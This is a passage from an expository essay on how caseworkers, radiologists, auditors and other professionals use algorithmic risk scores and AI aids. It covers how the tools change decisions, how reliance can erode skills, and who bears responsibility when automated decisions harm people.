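A worker who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation should investigate whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. If she comes to think it is nineteen times as bad, her threshold falls to 5 per cent. A tool could therefore lead to more investigations by making workers more worried about missing a case, even if their estimates of the risk stay the same.

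In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk when making decisions. They asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial or grant government loans. In the court cases, seeing a risk score made people respond more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, it made them more cautious, which reduced lending by 8.3 per cent. These shifts counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions.

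The participants were not officials, and their answers did not send anyone to jail. A judge who has spent years balancing liberty against risk may be harder to sway. People may also have worried too little about risk before they saw a score. Even so, a government that buys a tool to improve its forecasts is not deciding to lend less, and it might not notice if its staff started lending less.

### Combining a score with private information

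A worker who knows something the tool doesn't should use both. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds with the new fact = odds from the score × *a* / *b*.

Here *a* is how common the fact is among children with that score whom the authorities later remove, and *b* is how common it is among the other children with that score.

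In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of removal, so of 1,000 children with that score, 140 would go into care and 860 would not. Suppose callers report that a violent new partner has moved in for 30 per cent of the children who later go into care but only 5 per cent of the others. That is 42 of the 140 and 43 of the 860. A child with such a report therefore has a 42 in 85 chance of removal, or about 49 per cent.

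The worker also sees that the family has had six earlier reports. Suppose that, among all children, six earlier reports are four times as common in those who later go into care as in those who don't. If she multiplies the odds by four, she gets a chance of 80 per cent. But the tool had already used the earlier reports to produce the score of 15. If the score includes all the information they provide about the risk, she has counted them twice and the chance is still 49 per cent.

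Workers can also make the opposite mistake. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, believed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but their tool didn't use those records. A caseworker who ignored a conviction because they thought the score included it would have left it out of the decision entirely.

To avoid both mistakes, workers need to know what goes into the score. Allegheny told its workers little about this, to stop them choosing inputs that gave the result they wanted, but this made the score harder to use. Workers tried to work out the inputs by betting on scores and comparing slightly different versions of a case. One told Kawakami and colleagues that the allegations had no effect, then added new ones to an existing case and saw the score rise. The Allegheny tool has used broad types of allegation since 2018, so a worker who adjusts its score for the allegation may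 be counting part of it twice. A worker in the Colorado trial would not be, because the tool there didn't use the new report.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested how well professional radiologists combine evidence by varying whether they saw an AI prediction and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. Radiologists gave the AI less weight relative to their own reading than the ideal calculation would. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, so a shadow on an X-ray that influenced both the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction could be counted twice.

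Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would address the first error but could make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI. That conclusion may not apply to a hotline. A radiologist and an AI work largely from the same image, whereas a hotline worker has just heard a call about which the tool has little or no information.

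### Explaining scores away in Douglas County

Researchers seldom hear workers discuss a score as they decide. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 referrals (reports of possible abuse or neglect). The county had only recently introduced its tool, and a random draw determined which teams could see the score. Each team reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view. The teams with access looked up the score only after that.

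When a score matched the caseworkers' own judgment, they accepted it, and the researchers found no case of anyone questioning such a score. They set aside scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score clearly contradicted their judgment, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. They suggested that the tool relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to things like alcohol, or lacked information about the family's present circumstances.

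Only two decisions changed. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led them to look again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, the child already had an open referral, so the team saw no need for another. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling the first referral and proposed a joint investigation.

The middle scores were more informative than the teams thought. The scale divides children into twenty groups by rank, and risk rises steeply near the top. In Douglas County, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, while those scoring 20 had a 35 per cent chance. The riskiest groups pull up the average, so a child in the middle probably has a below-average risk. One team thought a score of 8 matched their own uncertainty, but it was mild evidence against removal. The screen also showed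 the percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

Many of the teams' objections were reasonable. The tool didn't use the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could easily score 1. But the teams looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, even though this omission would make the scores they agreed with just as unreliable.

The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial, published by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. Eiermann and colleagues summarise its findings: teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, but their treatment of low-risk referrals did not change. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers feared missing a child in danger. If so, the score changed how workers valued the outcomes, much as happened with Green and Chen's participants.

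### Attention to what had changed

The Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted it, and it assigned the score by team and day, so a family in the comparison group could move into the group with the tool at its next referral. For *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a trial that assigned the tool by family and kept each family in the same group throughout. It covered 4,681 children in another Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

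Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score (*p* = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores, and the screen-in rate was almost the same at every score with or without the tool.

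The tool changed which children the teams chose at each level of score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children screened in by teams with the tool, compared with 6 per cent of those screened in by teams without it. Children whom the teams with the tool screened out also had somewhat less harm afterwards. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues had found no relationship between scores and decisions, and took this as a sign that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The Colorado trial shows that this inference is risky, since a score can improve decisions without making teams more likely to choose high-scoring children.

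Grimon and Mills think that although the score addressed a narrower question than the workers did, it summarised a family's past and so helped them concentrate on information the tool lacked, such as the new report. Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this in the teams' notes, where references to siblings or custody became 4.1 percentage points more common (*p* = 0.059) and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", became 4.3 points more common (*p* = 0.039).

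The notes are weaker evidence than the hospital records. A note-taker who explains a high score by writing "prior history" adds to the count of time words, even if the team reasoned as before. A statistical model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had the tool did only slightly better than chance. The score may also have worked partly by reminding teams to look at a family's history, whatever the number was. However, families whose teams tried to look up a score and found it temporarily unavailable saw no benefit, which suggests that the score was more than a reminder.

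### When the score was wrong

A fault in Allegheny's software provided a different test of whether workers still weighed the evidence themselves. For a time after the tool's launch in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The errors in the scores were often small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

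After the launch, workers' decisions moved closer to the scores, but workers were less likely to follow a wrong score. When a score was too low, they generally still sent an investigator. They did slightly worse when a high score meant they needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

Workers agreed less often with wrong scores than with right ones, but this alone would prove little, because a worker who never looked at the score and decided on the real facts would do the same. That explanation is unlikely because decisions generally moved towards the scores, so at least some workers must have been using them.

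The workers could do this without private information because they could see the records that the software had miscounted, so a low score for a family with a long file should have looked odd. They would have had more trouble if the records had been wrong. Kawakami and colleagues later saw Allegheny workers checking scores against other sources in this way. In one case, the tool had counted a father's history as a risk to his child, but the worker knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child.

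### Why some scores change decisions and others don't

Rules about high scores can greatly change which referrals are investigated, even if workers weigh the evidence as they did before. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared almost 80,000 referrals from before and after Allegheny introduced its tool. Investigations increased mainly at scores of 18 to 20. For most referrals with these scores, workers see a notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to. The gap between Black and White children's investigation rates also narrowed most at these scores, by 6 percentage points.

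High scores also had the most effect in a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors with a score arranged more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk than supervisors without one, and there were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards. Little changed for children at lower risk.

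| Study | When workers saw the score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Eiermann and colleagues | After the team had reached a view | Two decisions |
| *Better Together?* | After hearing the new report, before deliberating | Which children teams investigated, but not how many |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | After reviewing the report and records, before making a recommendation | More investigations at the highest scores |
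| Baron and colleagues | Alongside the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | During morning meetings only | Slightly fewer investigations of low-risk referrals, with the effect fading |

Timing could explain much of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. Teams in Douglas County saw the score after they had committed to a view, so they had something to explain if the two differed. In the other county, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could influence what they discussed. But the counties also differed in other ways, and the researchers measured different things in each. Nobody knows whether Douglas County's teams made better choices about which children to investigate, because the trial there couldn't measure it.

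As workers gain experience with a tool, they may follow it more or less closely, apart from any change in their skill. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the tool's effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened. Their comparison relies on a technical limit that kept the score out of afternoon meetings, and they lacked exact records of which referrals went to morning meetings before the tool arrived. In Allegheny, by contrast, workers thought they had come to disagree with the tool less over the years. Some had stopped submitting objections because the replies only explained why the score was right. The difference may arise because workers who are free to ignore a score can lose interest in it, while those whose managers count overrides have a reason to keep following it.

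A worker who closes a case because of a low score could also be blamed for a child's death, while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. This would explain why high scores changed decisions in several counties and low scores seldom did. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied is an exception. It also offered informal assessments, and when workers used the tool, some families received one instead of a formal investigation. Workers could therefore act on a low score without dropping the family altogether.

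A score adds less when workers already have the information behind it. Nearly everything in the Colorado trial's tool came from records the teams could have looked up, so its main advantage was saving them the search. Workers in Allegheny said the score helped most when they were undecided, and one relied on it more when in a hurry. Several wanted the tool to show which facts or family members had raised the score. One wanted to remove items and see how the score changed, which would make double counting easier to spot.

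To separate timing from these other influences, a single county could show the score to some teams before they discuss a referral, to others only afterwards, and to a third group not at all. If timing matters, the first group should choose different children from the third, while the second should choose mostly the same children as the third. Recordings of the meetings would show whether seeing the score early changed which facts the teams discussed or only how strongly they argued for the same decision.

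## What happens to reasoning and skill over time

The studies of risk scores looked at decisions workers made while using the tool. The housing officer may use her ranking tool for ten years. By the time the city replaces it, she may be worse at ranking households without help, and she may have changed her mind about what a good ranking is.

An officer's skill could fade through disuse if she forgets how to do work that the tool now does for her. It could also change through adaptation, if she still decides cases every week but in a form that suits the tool, and keeps to that form after the tool is gone. Regular practice without the tool should protect her against disuse. It may do little against adaptation, because an officer who has learned to see a household as five facts would probably practise looking for the same five facts.

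### Judgement and reckoning

In their 2021 essay *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum warn that people who leave decisions to algorithms may change human morality, perhaps irreversibly.

They begin by separating judgement from "reckoning", a term they take from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Reckoning means processing data by rules towards a goal set beforehand. Drawing on John Dewey, they describe judgement as imagining what each course of action would be like in a particular situation and working out along the way which values are at stake. A person who judges may do some reckoning, but reckoning alone does not involve judgement.

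One of their examples is the COVID-19 pandemic. In some countries, they write, people kept questioning the data behind the forecasts and weighing the social and economic costs of each measure. In others, the infection rate and hospital capacity determined what happened. But other people had already judged that infections and hospital capacity should trigger a lockdown, and at what level. The housing tool likewise contains the city's judgement about who should wait. This narrows the distinction, but it still matters because a judgement stored in a rule can't respond to something that turns up later, such as a father who loses his sofa on Friday.

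Language models make even this harder to maintain. Moser and colleagues describe systems that learn from labelled examples, or by trial and error towards a fixed goal. A chatbot that has the officer's notes can point out the Friday deadline even though nobody wrote a rule about deadlines. Moser and colleagues could reply, as Smith does, that nothing matters to such a system. That may be true, but the officer can still use a good objection that the chatbot raises.

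According to this argument, people maintain their judgement by using it. They learn while forming a judgement and again when they reflect on the outcome, but many workers never find out the outcome. The housing officer seldom hears what happened to the families she refused, so she could rank households by hand for twenty years and become more confident but little more skilled. When people learn little from unaided work, they lose less by using a tool.

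Moser and colleagues then argue that tools displace this use of judgement, through what they call "ontological assimilation". To hand a decision to an algorithm, people have to recast it as a calculation, with its values settled in advance, and if they mistake the result for judgement, they stop exercising their own. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on AI in healthcare, gives a reason to expect the opposite from a well-designed tool. A doctor who can see how a model reached its recommendation has to consider whether to change her own view, which may make her a better doctor. The outcome depends on how people work with the tool, and field studies can show that better than philosophy can.

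The last step is from judgement to morality. People's norms guide their decisions, and successful ways of settling conflicts become norms, so if algorithms shape the decisions, they will eventually shape the norms too. Moser and colleagues mention people who come to think of health as whatever their fitness tracker measures, and children who picked up a commanding tone from talking to voice assistants.

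But the children's parents found the tone rude, so they still held the old norm. People can also change what they do without changing what they value, as when Allegheny's call screeners sent investigators to families they thought were safe. A change in values can be for the better, since a housing officer who stops favouring applicants with a good story may have become fairer.

The essay relies on illustrations and has no data on professionals. A city could collect some by asking its officers to rank invented households by hand and explain their reasons, once before the tool arrives and again five years later. Officers in a city without the tool would do the same. If only the officers with the tool came to argue that fairness requires ranking households by months without a home, that would be good evidence for the claim about morality.

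### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers have a similar worry in a form that is easier to test. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why the big professional firms had almost abandoned the expert systems they were promoting ten years earlier. These programs were meant to spread scarce expertise. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory and adds an account of the psychology behind it.

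The theory first covers who relies on a tool, meaning who uses its processes and output in making their own decisions. Among people with little or moderate experience, those with the least experience rely on it most. Experienced people rely on it when the task is hard for them, when they know the tool well, and when it seems to work through the problem as an expert would. Sutton and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100,000 credit risk assessments that supports this part of the theory.

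A novice has to gather and interpret the tool's inputs, which takes knowledge she doesn't have, and she can't tell whether its answer is reasonable. An expert can treat the tool as an "electronic colleague" and question its answers. According to the theory, relying on the tool should therefore lead novices to worse decisions when its expertise far exceeds theirs, and experts to better decisions when its expertise matches theirs.

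According to the theory, novices who use the tool for years never build expertise, because they put their effort into completing its screens and learn only the surface of the problem. Experts lose their expertise over time if the tool lets them skip too many decisions. Eventually the whole profession may stop developing, because fewer people are left to debate how to do the work.

Several studies that Sutton and colleagues review fit the short-term predictions. Among insolvency professionals, a system that gave advice made novices more biased and experts less biased. In another study, doctors dropped their own diagnosis if the system did not list it. They dropped a correct diagnosis in 5.2 per cent of all cases, though the more experienced doctors were less affected.

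In *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, Seow (2009) had company directors and students assess the risk of fraud in a set of accounts, some of them with a decision aid. The aid made knowledgeable directors worse at the task and inexperienced students better. Perhaps the students would otherwise have missed obvious warning signs, while the directors already knew more signs than the aid listed and it drew their attention away from the rest. Restrictive aids similarly lead people to overlook problems that no prompt mentions.

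A defender of the theory can answer that it predicts a benefit for experts only when the tool matches their expertise and lets them take part in the reasoning. That reply is fair if researchers measure the match before they see the results. Otherwise, they can attribute every disappointing result among experts to a poor match, and no experiment could count against the theory.

Seow's students performed better with the aid, but we can't tell from that whether they learned anything from it. To find out, researchers have to take the aid away and test the students without it.

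### Testing people without the tool

Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment by McCall and others in which one group of management accountants learned with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another searched printed materials. The system group did better on projects while learning. Several weeks later, when neither group had any materials to consult, the system group remembered less and performed worse.

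The clearest case of skill lost through disuse comes from a corporate finance department. A new system took over a tax planning task, and when the company withdrew the system a few years later, the staff who used to do the task no longer could. The system had taken the decision away from them, so this case does not show people adapting a decision to a tool.

Studies of auditors provide better evidence on adaptation. Dowling and colleagues asked auditors from several firms to identify the risks in an audit by hand, and compared those whose firms used highly restrictive software with those whose firms left them more freedom. Auditors from the restrictive firms did significantly worse. They had years of practice, but in the order and categories that the software laid down. However, auditors were not randomly assigned to firms, and the firms may also have differed in whom they hired and how they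 trained them. In a later study of a restrictive system, junior auditors believed they were better than their predecessors because they finished tasks so easily, but their seniors doubted that they could manage without the system.

An aid can also be designed to teach. Rose, McKay and colleagues (2012), in *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise*, built an expert's way of organising a problem into an aid, and found that students who used it came to organise the problem more as experts do. The students adapted their thinking to the tool, and benefited because its structure was better than their own. A new officer using the housing form would also learn to organise cases by its five fields, which are a poor structure.

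The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the tool with those done without AI in the three months after.

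| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large for such a short time, and the 19 doctors were experienced. But the study was observational. The centres did far more examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients may also have differed in ways the analysis did not capture.

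If AI did cause the fall, disuse is not an obvious explanation. The doctors were still doing almost half their examinations without AI, and three months is not long to forget a skill built up over thousands of procedures. They may instead have adapted to the AI, for example by scanning less actively while they waited for a mark on the screen, and carried that habit into examinations without it. Recording the doctors' eye movements in both periods could show whether this happened.

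A loss of unaided skill can still be worth accepting. Suppose AI finds *G* more adenomas per hundred patients than the doctors used to find alone, that their unaided rate has dropped by *L*, and that AI is running in a share *a* of examinations. Patients as a whole gain if

*aG* > (1 − *a*)*L*.

With the measured loss of 6 and a hypothetical gain of 4, a centre would have to use AI in more than 60 per cent of examinations for its patients to benefit overall. A hospital that used AI on alternate days would do worse than one that never used it.

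### Learning with language models

Language models may also affect whether beginners develop a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it. Those who had worked with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

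How much programmers learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task learned little, while those who asked it to explain the ideas and wrote the code themselves did about as well on the quiz as people without it. These subgroups were very small, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. They also took the quiz right after the work, so the study didn't test whether a programmer who uses the library every day for a year would catch up.

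The programmers who did badly had changed the steps of the task, so that they got working code before they understood the problem. Disuse doesn't explain their results, since nobody had learned the library beforehand. In the negotiation experiment by Ma and colleagues, a related result appeared among experienced people, who lost their usual lead over beginners when they had AI. They still had the skill, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have undone years of practice, but the way they worked with the chatbot made little use of it.

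### Radiologists who disagreed with AI

Moser and colleagues expect tools to displace judgement, but *Critical Engagement* suggests that tools can also give people practice in it. Cases where a professional and a tool disagree are a good place to look for these effects. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours observing over 1,000 diagnoses, starting in January 2019.

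In all three departments, the radiologist formed a view and then looked at the AI result, which came without an explanation. The two usually differed, and how the radiologists responded depended on the department.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in many thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook |
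| Greatest source of doubt | Missing a nodule, a small spot that may be cancer | Whether an abnormality is malignant | Little doubt until the AI result appeared |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area closely, often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same images again and kept their view |

In the lung department, one radiologist saw that the AI had marked three spots he had not. He went back to the scan, rejected one of them and added the other two to his diagnosis. His colleagues would zoom in on a marked area, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and pull up old scans. This let them judge whether the AI had been right to mark a spot, even though they could not find out why it had. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation".

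Radiologists in the other departments had less to gain from it or fewer means of doing it. Those reading mammograms saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. The AI was most useful for finding abnormalities, but they struggled mainly with deciding whether an abnormality was dangerous. In the bone age department, the AI gave answers such as 6 years 4 months, but the textbook gave ages only in whole years. One radiologist estimated a child's bone age at 8 or 9, and the AI's estimate was nearly 10. She checked the X-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her own answer.

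Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals accept or ignore AI results without relating them to their own reasoning, the arrangement is much closer to automation than to collaboration. That seems right for someone who accepts every result. But a radiologist who ignores the tool's marks loses only time and perhaps some good advice. She has still read the mammogram herself, so she practises her judgement as much as she did before the tool arrived.

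The lung specialists, who made the best use of the tool, also showed signs of depending on it. When a technical fault kept the AI results from loading, one of them messaged the technician, called, put the case aside, and finally, reluctantly, wrote the report. She may have been right to want the second opinion, since it sometimes helped her catch things she had missed. But nobody tested whether she had become worse at finding nodules alone. The hospital also lacked full information on what happened to its patients, so Lebovitz and colleagues could not say which department's habits led to better diagnoses.

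The tools have improved since 2019. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that radiologists now have AI that matches or exceeds their performance. When a radiologist disagrees with such a tool, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong, so she could learn more from each disagreement. But if she checks fifty disagreements and finds that the AI was right in nearly all of them, she has less reason to check the next.

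### Sales staff and fashionable data

Workers can keep a skill that their employer no longer wants. Pachidi and colleagues (2021), in *Make way for the algorithms*, followed a sales organisation that introduced an algorithm to predict what customers would do. The sales staff, who knew their customers through personal contact and long relationships, did not want the change but pretended to comply. Their apparent cooperation helped the technologists present the new system in a favourable light. In the end, the organisation came to rely on predictions from large datasets instead of close knowledge of customers, which was the outcome the staff had hoped to avoid.

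Pachidi and colleagues describe this as a change in the "regime of knowing", meaning what is worth knowing, how people should find it out, and who has the authority to decide. The organisation adapted around the staff, who had not forgotten how to talk to customers and at first had only pretended to change their work. This means that neither disuse nor adaptation by individual workers explains the change well. This is a single case and doesn't show whether sales rose or fell afterwards, but it suggests that workers who fill in a tool's fields for show can put their real work at risk, because managers who see only the completed fields may conclude that the fields are enough.

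Part of the difficulty is that people who know things in different ways struggle to combine what they know. Pachidi and Huysman (2024), in *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*, describe a sales organisation where the views of managers and data scientists differed so fundamentally that they could not combine their methods.

Reasoning and skill can fare better when experts help to build the algorithm. *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis* (Valentine and Hinds, 2021) draws on ten months of observation at a retail technology company. The company had divided decisions among a group of professionals in a way that made its organisation chart work like a decision tree, and nobody had examined how this affected the results. In related research, Valentine and Hinds found that building an algorithm made experts state and test their theories.

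This runs against Moser and colleagues' argument that recasting judgement as calculation impoverishes it. Suppose the housing officer has acted for years on the belief that families staying with relatives tend to lose their place without warning, and has never had to defend it. If the city asked her to help design a sixth field, she would have to say which families she meant and how soon they usually had to leave, and the city could compare her answer with its shelter records. She might learn that she was right about families staying with brothers or sisters but wrong about those staying with parents, and so understand her own work better than she did before the tool was proposed.

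The benefit goes to the people who help build the form. An officer hired the following year could fill in its six fields for a decade without learning why the sixth was there.

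## Who is responsible for the outcome

An officer who joins the city after it adds a sixth field could complete every form correctly, give the last flat to the household at the top of the ranking, and leave a needier family to spend the winter in a car. She signed the offer letter, but other people chose the fields and the weights. Her responsibility for what happened to that family depends on what she could have done, what she knew, and what her job was.

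### Control, knowledge and an assigned task

Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, set out three conditions that philosophers usually require for holding someone responsible. The person must be able to understand the moral significance of her actions, act freely and with some control, and know enough to be aware of the consequences. Most professionals meet the first condition, so arguments about responsibility at work tend to be about control and knowledge.

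Responsibility in an office also depends on who had the task. Sattlegger and colleagues use the philosopher Robert Goodin's account, in which having a task means seeing to it that a result comes about. The person has to satisfy herself that some process will produce the result, check now and then that it still works, and step in if it doesn't. If the officer's task is to house the neediest families, she hasn't done it just by completing the forms.

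People often excuse themselves by saying that they had no choice or didn't know. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who caused it or could reasonably have found out.

Designers also have a duty to make it possible for users to do their tasks responsibly, which Sattlegger and colleagues call meta-task responsibility. The Dutch tax authorities failed in this duty with a model they used from 2013 to 2019 to select childcare benefit applications for officials to check by hand. The officials saw a risk score without the reasons for it, so they couldn't tell that a foreign nationality had raised it. This is a fair excuse for not noticing the discrimination. But some families also had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, which an official handling the file could see. Her only excuse would be lack of control, since the benefits system left staff almost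 no room for leniency.

### How adaptation changes what people answer for

When the housing officer chooses between several defensible entries, she has more control over the outcome than is apparent from the form. Her figure for the father's months without a home may decide whether he gets a flat, so she can't attribute the whole result to the tool. She has even more control when she works backward from a result, because she knows what her entry will produce. Similarly, a loan officer who deletes a debt to get a customer past the cut-off can hardly blame the score for the result.

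A supervisor who reads "14" and "staying with family" in the officer's entry learns nothing about Friday. The officer is now the only person in the building who knows that the father is about to lose the sofa, so she has more responsibility for acting on it.

Changing the steps mainly reduces what the decision-maker knows. The officer who meets only the top fifteen households knows little about the other twenty-five. "I never met them" is a weak excuse if she chose this order to save herself time, but a much better one if her manager's deadline left time for only fifteen meetings. According to *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), organisations that introduce these tools often expect staff to decide faster while still holding them responsible for the decisions.

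A change in judgement is harder to assess. The officer in this case still knows that the sister has threatened to change the locks, and could act on it, but no longer sees why that is a reason to hurry. Most people would probably blame her less than a colleague who saw the urgency and ignored it, especially if everyone in the office ranks by months. But on Goodin's account she should have checked from time to time whether the ranking was identifying the neediest families. Once somebody has shown her a family it missed, she cannot use habit as an excuse for overlooking another.

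### The nearest wrong box

The form has no option that fits a father sleeping on a sofa, and the field can't be left blank, so the officer picks "staying with family". The father misses a flat by one place, and on Saturday he and his children are sleeping in the car.

Blaming her for the wrong entry would be unfair, because every available entry was wrong. But she may have been able to phone her supervisor, attach a note or ask for an override. If one of these would probably have worked and she tried none, she bears part of the blame for what happened on Saturday. If she phoned the supervisor and he told her to follow the ranking, most of that blame is his, because he knew about the problem and had the authority to act on it.

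She could instead pick a different wrong box that earns the father enough points for a flat. The children would then sleep indoors, but she would be responsible for what happens to the household he displaces, which she may never have met.

The city chose the four options. It can plausibly say that it didn't foresee the first case, but that excuse no longer holds once the officer reports the problem. If she reports it in March and the city leaves the list alone until September, and three more families lose out in the same way, the city is far more responsible for their losses than for the first family's. It controlled the form, knew about the fault and had the job of fixing it.

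When an officer works around a problem with the tool without reporting it, the city doesn't learn that the problem exists. The Polish counsellors ticked whatever answer seemed closest for homeless clients to get through the interview, but their entries gave the ministry no sign that the form lacked a suitable answer. Workers do have reasons to stay quiet. If the city treats every report as a complaint about extra work, or counts it against the person who made it, the city has caused its own ignorance and can't use it as an excuse.

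### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

People who ask who is responsible for the father's Saturday night may want to know whom to blame, who must pay, or who owes him an explanation. Blame is a moral judgement and depends on the conditions above. Legal liability means the law can make someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and an employer can be liable without having done anything blameworthy. Adensamer and colleagues link accountability to the duty to explain a decision to those entitled to ask. They cite a review of terminology which concluded that people can delegate responsibility for a task but usually not accountability for it.

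Workers may have to explain decisions they didn't make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers, including five in banking, where automated systems approved or refused loans and the bankers had to explain refusals to customers. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI. The doctors in the study still made the final decision, so they wanted to check the AI's advice, whereas the bankers needed reasons and alternatives they could offer customers. Sixteen interviews can't show how common either arrangement is.

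In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology instead, and the person is harmed. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

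The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). When a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its users may be unable to control it. If it then does harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. A responsibility gap could easily lead to a moral crumple zone, because people tend to look for a culprit and the operator is the easiest to find.

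Asking who decided to use the machine closes some of these gaps. Sattlegger and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses an algorithm for sensitive decisions takes ownership of how those decisions are made, and so can't blame the algorithm for its output. They borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an automated process to distance oneself from a suspect decision. The argument works well against a director who bought a system without testing it, but less well against an official who had to use it.

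### What mock jurors decide

Experiments give some support to Elish's concern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human.

Medicine is a closer parallel to decision support because the doctor receives advice and can reject it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine they were jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that the AI had also found nothing, and others that the AI had detected the problem but the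 radiologist had disagreed.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI detected it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with the AI, and agreeing with it did little to protect the radiologist. The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient.

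A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to order a further scan whenever the AI marked something, even if she was confident that it was harmless. If she changed her decisions for legal protection, patients would undergo unnecessary tests. The experiment included only cases in which the patient was ill. Radiologists don't get sued for correctly dismissing false alarms, so juries never hear about those decisions.

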